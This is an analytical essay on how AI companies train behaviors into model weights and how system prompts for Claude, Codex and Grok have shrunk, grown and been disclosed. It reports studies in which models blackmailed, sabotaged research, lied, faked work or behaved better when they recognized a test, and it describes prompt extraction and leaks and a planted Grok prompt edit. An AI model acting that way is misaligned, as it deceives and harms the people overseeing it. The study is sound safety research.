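A common version compares answers within a group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the same question without seeing the instruction, and two of them comply with it. The grader gives those two a score of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two compliant answers more probable, in proportion to their advantage of 0.75 over the average, and the other six less probable, in proportion to their deficit of 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Many versions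 also subtract a penalty, again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving too far from the original model.

In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote policies as decision trees about pictures of simple objects, with up to six layers of conditions. With a six-layer text policy in its prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, chose the right action only 13% of the time, so training it to copy its prompted answers would have taught it mostly wrong actions. After fine-tuning on examples of correct reasoning, the model reached 18% with no policy in the prompt. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 47% with one algorithm and 68% with another.

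The best method reached 78%. It first trained the model on the policy text and worked examples. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote half of its attempts with the policy in context, and the training treated these attempts as if the model had written them without it. This got around the problem of the eight failures, since unaided attempts at a complex policy rarely earned any score. The small trained model still did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, which scored 90% with the policy in its prompt.

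Wang and colleagues also tried training the model with the policy in the prompt and then removing it. The results were close to random, because the model had learned to use text that was no longer there. Their best method therefore starts with the policy text but then trains the model on inputs without it.

A grader can also reward the wrong thing. When Bai and colleagues trained an assistant for too long against their preference model, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. None of the 16 principles called for such phrases, but they presumably scored well. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

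### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they use their behavioral specifications, Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, in training. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes much of the data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers.

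*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how this works. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. This only reduced the rate to 15%.

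They then generated the transcripts with a few extra sentences in the system prompt, describing an assistant that opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. They deleted these sentences before training, and after training the rate fell to about 3%. Claude resisted the temptation in every transcript of both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often with the extra sentences, and these explanations seem to account for most of the drop.

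The researchers had even better results with examples that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the researchers expect its effect to carry over to more situations. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a test on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

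OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that no single method teaches everything in its Model Spec, and that instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often need different techniques. It also said that the Model Spec used to tell models to show their work before answering problems that need calculation, but that current models "naturally learn this behavior through reinforcement learning". This is the closest OpenAI comes to describing an instruction that training made unnecessary, but the word "naturally" suggests that the training rewarded correct answers and that models started showing their work because it helped. If so, the behavior came from general improvement rather than from training aimed at it.

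OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios and reports broad improvement over successive models, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by newer rules.

It is well documented that both companies generate answers with guidance in the prompt, remove the guidance, and train on the result. These accounts do not include an example of either company doing this with individual lines of the Claude or ChatGPT system prompt. Anthropic could easily have used this method to train Claude not to write stage directions in asterisks, for example, but that is a guess based on the tools it has.

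### What the student copies and what it misses

A student can pick up its teacher's faults along with the behavior the company wants. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write their advice data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove. Claude also rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior after training rose from about 1% to 19%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares several reasoning models as teachers and finds that the larger ones answer the training prompts more safely. So a company that uses a small teacher to save money will have more bad examples to filter out.

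The training examples also have to cover the situations in which the rule should apply. Snell and colleagues gave each of four tasks a number and trained a model to learn which number stood for which task. When each number appeared in training only with the kind of text that belonged to its task, the model learned to mostly ignore the numbers. It did the right task 68% of the time when given the right number, but when given the wrong number, it still did the text's usual task correctly 61% of the time. When the researchers instead mixed all kinds of text under every number, the 61% fell to 16%, while accuracy with the right number stayed about the same, at 70%. A test that used only the right numbers would have missed this difference between the two models.

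Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, and Kutasov and colleagues now think this is the main reason the model behaved badly when it acted as an agent with tools. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on honeypots, and it almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Many businesses give their assistants their own names, so this is not an unusual case.

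Exceptions are especially hard to learn from examples, since a model may see far fewer examples of the exception than of the general rule. Nobody seems to have measured this on a real assistant's prompt, but the decision trees of Wang and colleagues are a fair substitute, because each layer adds another condition. Their models often cited conditions that did not exist in the policy. The researchers compared how often each condition appeared in the model's reasoning with how often it should have, and found an average discrepancy of 39.7 after fine-tuning on examples. Basic reinforcement learning produced many more correct answers but left the discrepancy at 38.7. Only the method that also trained on the policy text reduced it substantially, to 7.1.

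Anthropic has proposed a similar method, called model spec midtraining, for its own specifications. The model first trains on documents that discuss what the specification says and why, then on examples of good behavior. The method includes the documents because examples alone often fit several different rules.

### Side effects and contrary prompts

Training on one behavior changes weights that other behaviors depend on. When Ye and colleagues distilled lessons about a small grid game into a student model using the teacher's answers, the student's score on an unrelated instruction-following test fell from 67.3 to 65.1. When they used the student's own answers, the score fell only to 67.1. The gap was larger when they distilled the safety prompt and tested the model on medical questions. The student trained on its own answers stayed near its original score and scored about four points higher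 than the one trained on the teacher's. Wang and colleagues found that general reasoning declined most when they fine-tuned on a small dataset, which is a problem for a company with only a few good examples of the behavior it wants.

Later training can also partly undo earlier training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports on o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that researchers trained not to lie, fake work or hide rule-breaking. The training greatly reduced deceptive behavior but did not eliminate it, and further training on capabilities reversed some of the gains. Part of the improvement also seems to come from the models recognizing that they are being tested, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

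A trained behavior may also give way when a prompt asks for something else. OpenAI wants this to happen for much of the Model Spec, such as tone and format, and only the hard rules should hold against any instruction from a developer or user. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving their trained models a changed policy in the prompt. The best model for the six-layer text policies followed the new version 59% of the time, compared with 78% for the one in its weights. For policies that included pictures, it followed both versions 85% of the time. Fine-tuning a model only to give the right answers, with no reasoning, made it worse at following a new text policy, which it did 5% of the time, down from 13% before any training.

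Putting the original policy back into the prompt also hurt performance. One model trained with the full method scored 66% on the text policies without the policy in its context and 35% with it. After the first stage, training used only inputs without the policy, so the model may have become unused to the longer prompt. Keeping an old instruction as a precaution after the model has internalized it could therefore make the model's behavior worse.

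## How much prompts have shrunk, and where they have grown

Since September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both shortened the prompts of their coding agents, in one case by over 80%. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's published prompt for the Claude chat apps has more than doubled. These figures are hard to compare directly because they count different things, including lines, tokens, words and the total text used in a test run.

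### The first cuts, September 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025 along with a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, but users can see parts of it while the program runs, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the old and new versions. Anthropic removed 26 lines and added 7, which shortened the prompt by about 10%, from 188 lines to 169. The tool descriptions shrank by about 2%, from 869 lines to 851.

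Many of the deleted lines were general programming advice. For example, Claude was supposed to study a codebase's conventions before editing it and never assume that a library was available. The article suggests that reinforcement learning had made this advice unnecessary, but its only evidence is the deletions.

The rules on git, the program that records changes to a codebase, got longer. Version 1 already banned changing git's settings. In version 2.0, Anthropic added bans on destructive commands, skipping automatic checks, and force-pushing to the main branch, which can erase other people's work. The new git list is longer than the seven lines Anthropic added to the prompt, so at least some of it must be in the tool descriptions, which a line count of the prompt doesn't include.

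Another deleted rule forbade Claude from adding comments to code unless the user asked for them. The prompt that Anthropic cut in 2026 had a similar rule, so the company seems to have dropped it for Sonnet 4.5 and later brought a version of it back.

OpenAI made a larger cut in the same month. Its coding agent for the terminal, Codex CLI, could run either GPT-5 or GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on software work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* for developers (Leo, 2025), the GPT-5-Codex prompt has about 60% fewer tokens than the GPT-5 prompt.

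Leo attributes one of the deletions to training. GPT-5-Codex no longer needs the GPT-5 prompt's section on planning because OpenAI trained it to produce good plans. This explanation is more specific than OpenAI's remark that models learned to show their work "naturally". Under Leo's explanation, planning was a target of training, as the strict definition of internalization requires. But Leo doesn't report how well either model plans without the section. OpenAI also kept a shorter passage on the planning tool, including a rule against single-step plans.

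Requests for preambles were deleted for a different reason. Developers often ask a coding agent for these short messages, which tell the user what the agent is about to do. GPT-5-Codex no longer writes them, and asking for them makes it likely to stop before it finishes the task.

### The 80% cut to Claude Code

Anthropic announced a much bigger cut on July 24, 2026, in a post by Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code. It had removed over 80% of the system prompt for newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, and reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

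Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, had discussed the cut on stage earlier that month, and Willison (2026) published the transcript as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Wu describes the 80% as a reduction in tokens and says that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older models still get the full one. A list of Codex CLI's prompt files on TechDevNotes shows that OpenAI also writes separate prompts for different models. A user who switches models in either program therefore probably switches prompts too, and may think the model caused a difference that came from the prompt.

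The 80% reduction covers only the system prompt, not the text that Anthropic moved into skills and tool descriptions. Claude Code now also loads the full definitions of some tools only when the model searches for them.

The simulated session in Anthropic's documentation gives a rough idea of the effect on a real request. Its system prompt took up 4,200 of the 7,850 tokens the model received before the user typed anything. Cutting the prompt by 80%, to 840 tokens, would shrink the opening context by about 43%, to 4,490 tokens. The reduction would be smaller if any of the deleted text moved into descriptions that load at the start.

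Wu's account of the team's testing clarifies what Anthropic means by "coding evaluations". The team mainly optimizes for capability, giving Claude a full description of a task and the codebase and checking whether it fixes the bugs and passes the tests. Users also care how Claude behaves while it works. They dislike it when Claude tells them it is time to go to sleep, or finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. In July the team was still building tests for such habits, working through user complaints in order of priority, and Wu said the tests did not cover everything.

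The evaluation result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves. An agent could pass every test and still annoy its user or take a risk that happened to turn out well.

"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the tests could detect, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks. If Claude attempted 500 separate tasks with each prompt and passed about 80% of them, the two scores could differ by up to five percentage points by chance. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt edit improved the output, Wu said no, though the team does a lot to avoid making things worse.

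### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave similar advice when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal coding-agent runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, reduced total tokens by 41–66%, and reduced cost by 33–67%.

The token figure includes everything the agent read and wrote during a run, so it can't be compared with the 80% for Claude Code. OpenAI doesn't say how much shorter the prompts were, or whether the 10–15% gain is relative or in percentage points. A starting score of 60 would rise to 66–69 if the gain is relative, or to 70–75 if it is in points. Readers also can't tell how bad the longer prompts were without seeing them, which matters because deleting repetition from a bloated prompt will probably help more than trimming a well-edited one.

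OpenAI acknowledges these limits and calls the ranges "directional". It advises developers to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions at a time, and rerun the same tests, keeping any example or style rule that corrects a measured fault. Some commentary was much less careful. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) warned developers whose instruction file still looked like a manual for GPT-5.5 that they were "actively degrading" their results. That may be true of some of them, but a sample of OpenAI's internal runs can't show it for any particular developer.

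OpenAI's advice for its next generation of models is longer again. *Using GPT-6.2* contains about 850 words of suggested instructions for habits that OpenAI has seen in the new models. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra may stop to propose a next step when it could take it, and after a long task it can carry private shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer. Few developers would need all 850 words, since OpenAI recommends each instruction only to those who notice the habit. OpenAI also suggests reconsidering instructions such as "be concise", because Astra is already more concise than earlier models.

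| Change | What the figure counts | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 to 2.0, September 2025 | Lines in the system prompt | About 10% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex in Codex CLI, September 2025 | Tokens in the system prompt | About 60% |
| Claude Code for the newest models, July 2026 | Tokens in the system prompt | Over 80% |
| Leaner prompts for GPT-5.6, July 2026 | All tokens used in test runs | 41–66% |

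### Why companies cut

Cost is the most obvious reason, since the harness sends the system prompt with every request. An agent makes many requests per task, because each tool result goes back to the model as new input.

Take the 3,360 tokens that an 80% cut would remove from the simulated Claude Code prompt, and a session with 50 requests. Suppose that input costs $5 per million tokens, a round figure chosen for the example. Without caching, the company or developer pays the full price every time:

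3,360 × 50 = 168,000 tokens, or $0.84

With caching, the first request stores the text and later requests reuse it. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for GPT-5.6, and less than the normal price to reuse it. If reuse costs a tenth of the normal price, the session costs as much as

3,360 × (1.25 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 20,700 tokens at full price, or $0.10

Caching therefore removes about 88% of the possible saving. The remaining ten cents a session still adds up to about $100,000 over a million sessions, which matters to a large provider, but it is small next to the cost of everything else an agent reads and writes. If OpenAI's test runs used caching, shorter prompts alone can't easily explain cost reductions of 33–67%, and the agents probably also took fewer steps.

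Space is a weaker reason than it used to be. The same 3,360 tokens fill about a third of one percent of a million-token context window. Accuracy gets worse as the context fills, but in a long coding session most of the context is code and tool output.

Wu and Shihipar put more weight on the quality of the instructions. According to Wu, the team reviewed the whole prompt and found instructions that were right about 90% of the time. Because Claude always receives the prompt, it also applied them in the other 10%. One instruction required Claude to verify its work after every user interface change, which makes sense for a new feature but wastes time when the user only wants one word replaced.

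Prohibitions cause a related problem. Shihipar says that Claude reacts very strongly to "do not do this" and can get very confused when a user or a skill later calls for it. OpenAI has seen a similar problem in GPT-5.6, which may request approval for safe actions that don't need it when a prompt repeats "ask first" in several places.

Examples are the most surprising item on the list, because including them has long been standard prompting advice. Shihipar reports that models of about the Opus 4 generation worked best with many examples, but that removing them was "extremely helpful" with newer models, because Claude came up with better ideas than the examples contained. Willison replied that this contradicted one of his top tips. Anthropic now recommends designing tools whose options make their use clear. For example, a to-do tool whose only statuses are pending, in progress and completed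 already gives Claude a good idea of how to use it.

These are reports from people who tested the changes, and OpenAI's experience partly supports them. But neither company has published an experiment measuring the effect of removing only the examples or only the prohibitions.

### Claude's chat prompts

Shihipar says older models needed the long Claude Code prompt and newer ones don't. If better models made long prompts unnecessary in general, the prompts for Claude's chat apps should have shrunk too. The table gives approximate word counts for core prompts that Anthropic has published since September 2025.

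| Model | Date of prompt | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 1,600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 3,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 3,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 4,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 4,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | November 2026 | 4,100 |

(Patsakis and colleagues give 2,677 words for Fable 5, perhaps because they used a different copy or a different way of counting.)

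The table can't show whether the whole prompt grew, because Anthropic may have moved text into the core from blocks it doesn't publish. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier* puts a leaked copy of the full Fable 5 prompt at about 120 kilobytes, five or six times the length of the core.

Anthropic added roughly a thousand words to the Opus 5 prompt between July and October without releasing a new version of the model, so the growth can't be due to changes in training. The November prompt has rules that were not in Fable 5's June prompt, including about 200 words on doses of children's medicine and several hundred on politicians and on helping people decide how to vote.

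The columns give the number of words on each subject in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, to show where the growth came from.

| Subject | Sonnet 4.5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wellbeing | 170 | 990 | 930 |
| Child safety | 60 | 420 | 420 |
| Tone and formatting | 430 | 320 | 490 |
| Lyrics, text and images under copyright | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Wellbeing and child safety account for nearly three quarters of the prompt's growth from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. In 2025 Anthropic had a general rule against encouraging self-destructive behavior. By June 2026 it had added separate rules on how to discuss safety planning with a suicidal person, which substitutes for self-harm the model should never suggest, and how to respond to someone who has had a bad experience with a crisis service.

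The part of the prompt on tone and formatting shrank by about a quarter between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, but in Fable 5.1 it grew longer than it had been for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic first dropped rules about emojis and actions in asterisks, for example, then added new ones on brevity, clichés and short progress updates. One would most expect training to replace instructions in this area, since the rules rarely change and users see the results in every conversation.

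Anthropic has also made it cheaper to keep a long chat prompt. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt gave the current date in its second sentence, so each change of date invalidated the cache for almost the whole prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt gives the date a few lines from the end, which Willison points out makes sense for caching.

### The copyright rules in Fable 5.1

About 700 of the roughly 900 words Anthropic added to the prompt between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are about copyright. The first new paragraph forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. It covers some likely workarounds, such as writing out a melody note by note, or pasting in a song one line at a time and claiming to have written it. Once Claude has refused a request, it must also refuse narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation.

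Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, but Claude has to rely on its own knowledge of the date and refuses if it is unsure. Works published before 1931 were out of copyright in the United States by 2026, so the rule is slightly stricter than American law.

A much longer passage applies the same idea to pictures, including those that Claude draws by writing code. Claude doesn't reproduce a particular artwork, book cover or logo, and doesn't draw a known character, even in a new pose or style. It judges a request by what the finished picture would show, so describing a character without naming it makes no difference. It also doesn't explain how to bring a drawing closer to the original, because a user could then ask for those changes one by one.

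Willison doubts it was a coincidence that the prompt appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. As for the rules on pictures, he suggests that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for them to matter. Anthropic has given no reason. The lawsuit plausibly explains the paragraph on lyrics, but not why the core prompts for Opus 5 still had no such paragraph in October and November. Anthropic may have put that model's rule in a block it doesn't publish.

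The new passage also contains two worked examples, less than two months after Shihipar advised against using them. In one, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent Fable 5.1 the parent's message, it offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. Since he had copied the message from the prompt, this isn't a fair test of how the model handles other requests. Still, it illustrates Shihipar's point that examples narrow the model's choices. For a refusal, Anthropic may well prefer a predictable answer to a creative one.

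### Why coding and chat prompts went different ways

Much of the text that Anthropic removed from Claude Code's prompt was about how to write good software. A model that has become better at programming can often work this out from the codebase and the request. But many of the rules Anthropic added to the chat prompts reflect company decisions. Claude couldn't work out from general ability alone that Anthropic wants it to refuse the last two lines of a song but allow a sonnet by Shakespeare. It could learn this in training, but until it does, the prompt has to include the rule.

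The git rules in Claude Code 2.0 fit this explanation, because Anthropic made them stricter while deleting general advice on coding. A rule against force-pushing adds little text to the prompt, and it prevents serious damage when the model would otherwise have misbehaved. A company will also be slow to delete rules on self-harm, even if the model rarely needs them, because a single failure could be terrible and is hard to catch in a test.

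The products also differ. Breunig describes prompts as having to keep up with changes in both models and products. The chat apps serve a much wider public than Claude Code does, including people who ask about medicine, elections and family crises, and each new kind of complaint can lead to a new rule. Coding also has automatic tests, so Anthropic could delete most of the Claude Code prompt and see fairly quickly whether the code still worked, but no comparable test exists for a conversation with someone who is grieving.

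The chat prompts may also simply be too long. They could have some of the same problems that Wu and Shihipar found in Claude Code. For instance, the Fable 5.1 prompt has one rule to give a high-level summary unless the person asks for depth, and another to balance "a dense comprehensive answer" against the need to scan it quickly. Anthropic has not published a test of Claude's chat behavior with most of the core prompt removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of those 4,100 words the newest models still need.

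## What companies disclose about prompts and intended behavior

Outsiders can read a system prompt only if the company publishes it or somebody extracts it from the product. Once a company trains a behavior into the weights instead, there is no prompt text for that behavior, and outsiders depend on other documents, mainly behavioral specifications and changelogs, to learn what the company intended.

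### Six companies compared

The table shows what six large AI companies publish as of late 2026. The entries on Google's and Meta's chat prompts are based on *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that neither company disclosed any system prompts for its most advanced systems.

| Company | Chat prompts | Coding-agent prompts | Behavioral specification | Record of changes |
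|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt | Not published | Claude's constitution | Dated prompts |
| OpenAI | Not published | In the source code of Codex CLI | Model Spec | Release notes, Model Spec changelog |
| xAI | Published, but apparently out of date | Source code of Grok Build | None known | Edit history of the published prompts |
| Google | Not published | In the source code of Gemini CLI | Short policy guidelines for the Gemini app | Release notes |
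| Microsoft | No public archive known | In the source code of Copilot Chat for VS Code | Draft code of conduct | Release notes |
| Meta | Not published | None known | None known | Model cards for Llama models |

Meta suggested a system prompt in its Llama 4 documentation for developers who run the model themselves, but this doesn't show which system prompt the Meta AI app uses.

OpenAI publishes the system prompt for its coding agent, Codex CLI, because the tool is open source, but it doesn't publish ChatGPT's. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes a rule from the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 that bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Presumably OpenAI added the rule because the model kept bringing them up. The source code also contains text that the harness adds partway through a session. For example, in April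 2026 OpenAI gave Codex a command for pursuing a goal over many turns, and the two prompt files that keep the agent going were public.

Anthropic does the opposite. It publishes a prompt for the Claude apps but not for Claude Code, which is closed source, or for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Willison had to intercept Claude Code's requests in October 2025 to see what it was sending. So Anthropic doesn't publish the prompt behind the best-known cut, the 80% reduction of July 2026.

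The same division applies to tool descriptions. An open-source harness has to include its tool definitions, but Anthropic leaves them out of the chat prompts it publishes.

Even with an open-source harness, a developer may not see everything the model receives, because the provider can add text on its own servers. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt, and got the right answer. A model can't learn today's date from its weights, so OpenAI must have been supplying it. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looks like the hidden text, which also set the length of answers to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison thought the extracted text was probably accurate and wished OpenAI would document it. xAI, by contrast, had published the text it adds to API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute.

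OpenAI does not seem to guard its chat prompts closely. When it launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on system instructions written with teachers and other specialists. Willison asked ChatGPT for these instructions in several ways and got the same text each time.

### Anthropic's dated prompts

Anthropic began publishing its chat prompts in August 2024, and the oldest in the archive date from that July. It adds a new entry when it revises an existing model's prompt. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had counted three entries each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

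Outsiders can use an archive like this to check claims about how the prompts have changed. Willison keeps a copy that makes versions easy to compare, and a program checks for new entries every day. The Fable 5.1 prompt refers people who ask about illegal drugs to three harm-reduction websites. Willison ran a script over every earlier prompt on record and found that none included a web address outside Anthropic's own sites.

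In the July and October prompts for Opus 5, Anthropic described the then-current Fable model as having additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", meaning research on language models. The November prompt, which introduces Fable 5.2, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. Few people would have noticed the change without dated copies of the prompts. Anthropic may have lifted the third safeguard or merely shortened the sentence.

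The archive is seriously limited. Anthropic now states on the archive's index page that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used in chats with web search turned on.

The earlier wording of Anthropic's page had no such caveat. It already referred to a separate page for each model, an arrangement Willison first noticed in September 2026, so Anthropic probably added the caveat quite recently. Before then, a careful reader would have known that the tool descriptions were missing, because Willison had pointed this out in May 2025, but could still have assumed that every Claude user got the published core.

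### The end_conversation rules

Claude's rules for ending abusive conversations are no longer in the published prompt, but they seem to remain in an unpublished part. Under Anthropic's June 2026 prompt for Fable 5, Claude could use the end_conversation tool when a user mistreated it, after a single warning. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool. Its instructions are instead that Claude needn't apologize to someone who is unnecessarily rude and shouldn't become increasingly submissive if the person is abusive. The published Opus 5 prompts have almost the same wording and also leave out the tool.

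Anyone comparing the two Fable prompts would conclude that Anthropic had changed its policy. Willison's archive includes summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and its summary described the new advice as replacing the old procedure of warning the user and then ending the conversation. (Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own prompts, since their text might influence its opinion of them.)

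Willison then asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, and the model described two uses for it. If the user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that they understand this is permanent. If the user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. The model said these rules came from one of several blocks in its context that follow the core prompt and cover particular tools and features.

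A model's account of its context is fairly weak evidence, because models can invent plausible details. Fable 5.1 could also have learned the policy in training, since Anthropic had publicly described a similar one in August 2025. But a model can call a tool only if the harness gives it a definition of that tool, so if Fable 5.1 can end conversations, it must be receiving some unpublished text about end_conversation. Anthropic's statement about feature-specific versions also fits the model's explanation.

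The rule therefore probably moved to another layer, and it may also have changed, since making several attempts at redirection is more lenient than giving a single warning. Someone with only the published prompts could easily have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the policy or, worse, had trained the behavior into the weights.

### The published and leaked Fable 5 prompts

Leaks give some idea of how much text Anthropic leaves out. The pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator posted what was supposedly the full Fable 5 prompt within about a day of the model's release, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. PaperAgent's *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents* puts the leaked text at 1,585 lines and about 120 kilobytes, or roughly 120,000 characters. Anthropic's page for the same model has about 22,000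 characters, less than a fifth as many.

Anthropic has not published about four fifths of the leaked Claude Fable 5 system prompt, but much of that text covers tools and other product features rather than how Claude should behave. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes the leak as the whole product prompt, including text on memory, tools and artifacts (documents and small programs that Claude makes for the user). PaperAgent assigns about 46% of the lines to tools. If tools also account for 46% of the roughly 120,000 characters, about 65,000 are left for everything else. Subtracting the 22,000 that Anthropic publishes would leave about 43,000 characters of unpublished instructions outside the tool section, almost twice the length of the published core. This estimate is very rough because lines differ in length.

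The two texts also come from different kinds of session. Anthropic's version is for chats with web search off, whereas the leaked one includes search instructions. The app adds blocks of text depending on which features are on, so the prompt would be much shorter than 120,000 characters for a user with most of them off.

A leaked prompt may also be inaccurate. People usually extract a prompt by getting the model to recite it, and the model may skip or garble a passage. Several extractions that agree word for word are much better evidence than a single extraction.

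Some of the unpublished text matters to users. Breunig compares leaked prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and quotes a rule on sensitive information, which seems to govern what Claude may remember about a person from one chat to the next. The rule's list of financial details includes income, debts and credit scores. In the newer version, Anthropic added that savings goals, the name of someone's bank, and regular payments such as rent and car loans do not count as financial details and are "storable". The published Fable 5 prompt contains nothing about this rule, although many users would probably care more about it than about most of the core prompt.

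The gap is wider for Fable 5.1. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* reports that the leaked file is 269 kilobytes, so the 28,000 published characters are about a tenth of it. The person who extracted the second prompt may have had more features turned on, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic became more secretive between June and September.

### Grok's public prompts

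xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, started publishing its prompts after an embarrassing incident. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorization, and the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in replies to posts about other things. xAI explained that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to require a review before employees could change them, and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock. The first prompts it released included an instruction that Grok is "extremely skeptical", as techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports.

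This was the second unauthorized edit in a few months. In February 2025 an employee had added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. (The Future of Life Institute dates this to 2024, apparently by mistake.) Users found the instruction because Grok would show its prompt to anyone who asked. Igor Babuschkin of xAI defended this openness, writing "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason" in a now-deleted post that Willison quotes.

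The February edit to Grok's prompt is a good argument for keeping contested instructions in a readable prompt. An employee could not have trained the same bias into Grok's weights in an afternoon. But if someone had done so over a few weeks, users would have had only a suspicious pattern of answers as evidence, because there would have been no written instruction to read.

xAI didn't always keep its promise. In July 2025 it blamed another episode on prompt text that had never appeared in the public files. Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the files by hand, and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. In November, the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its products.

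Since then, the updates seem to have stopped. In September 2026, xAI updated several other projects but still listed November 18, 2025 as the date of the last change to its prompt files. Anthropic published prompts for at least eight new Claude models during those ten months. It would be surprising if xAI had left Grok's instructions unchanged for that long, so the files are not a reliable guide to what Grok receives now. The lack of updates may also be why Willison, writing in April 2026, called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

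### What specifications reveal

A behavioral specification can partly replace a prompt as a source of information, because it describes intended behavior whether the company achieves it through instructions or training. If a company deletes a rule from its prompt after training the model to follow it, but keeps the rule in the specification, the public can still know what the company wants.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which both can override. OpenAI publishes the source text on GitHub with test prompts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another from October 29, 2026.

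In the August update, OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models that don't work through a problem before they answer. This is much like deleting a line from a system prompt because newer models no longer need it. OpenAI gave the reason for its change, whereas readers of Anthropic's prompt archive have to guess why a line was deleted.

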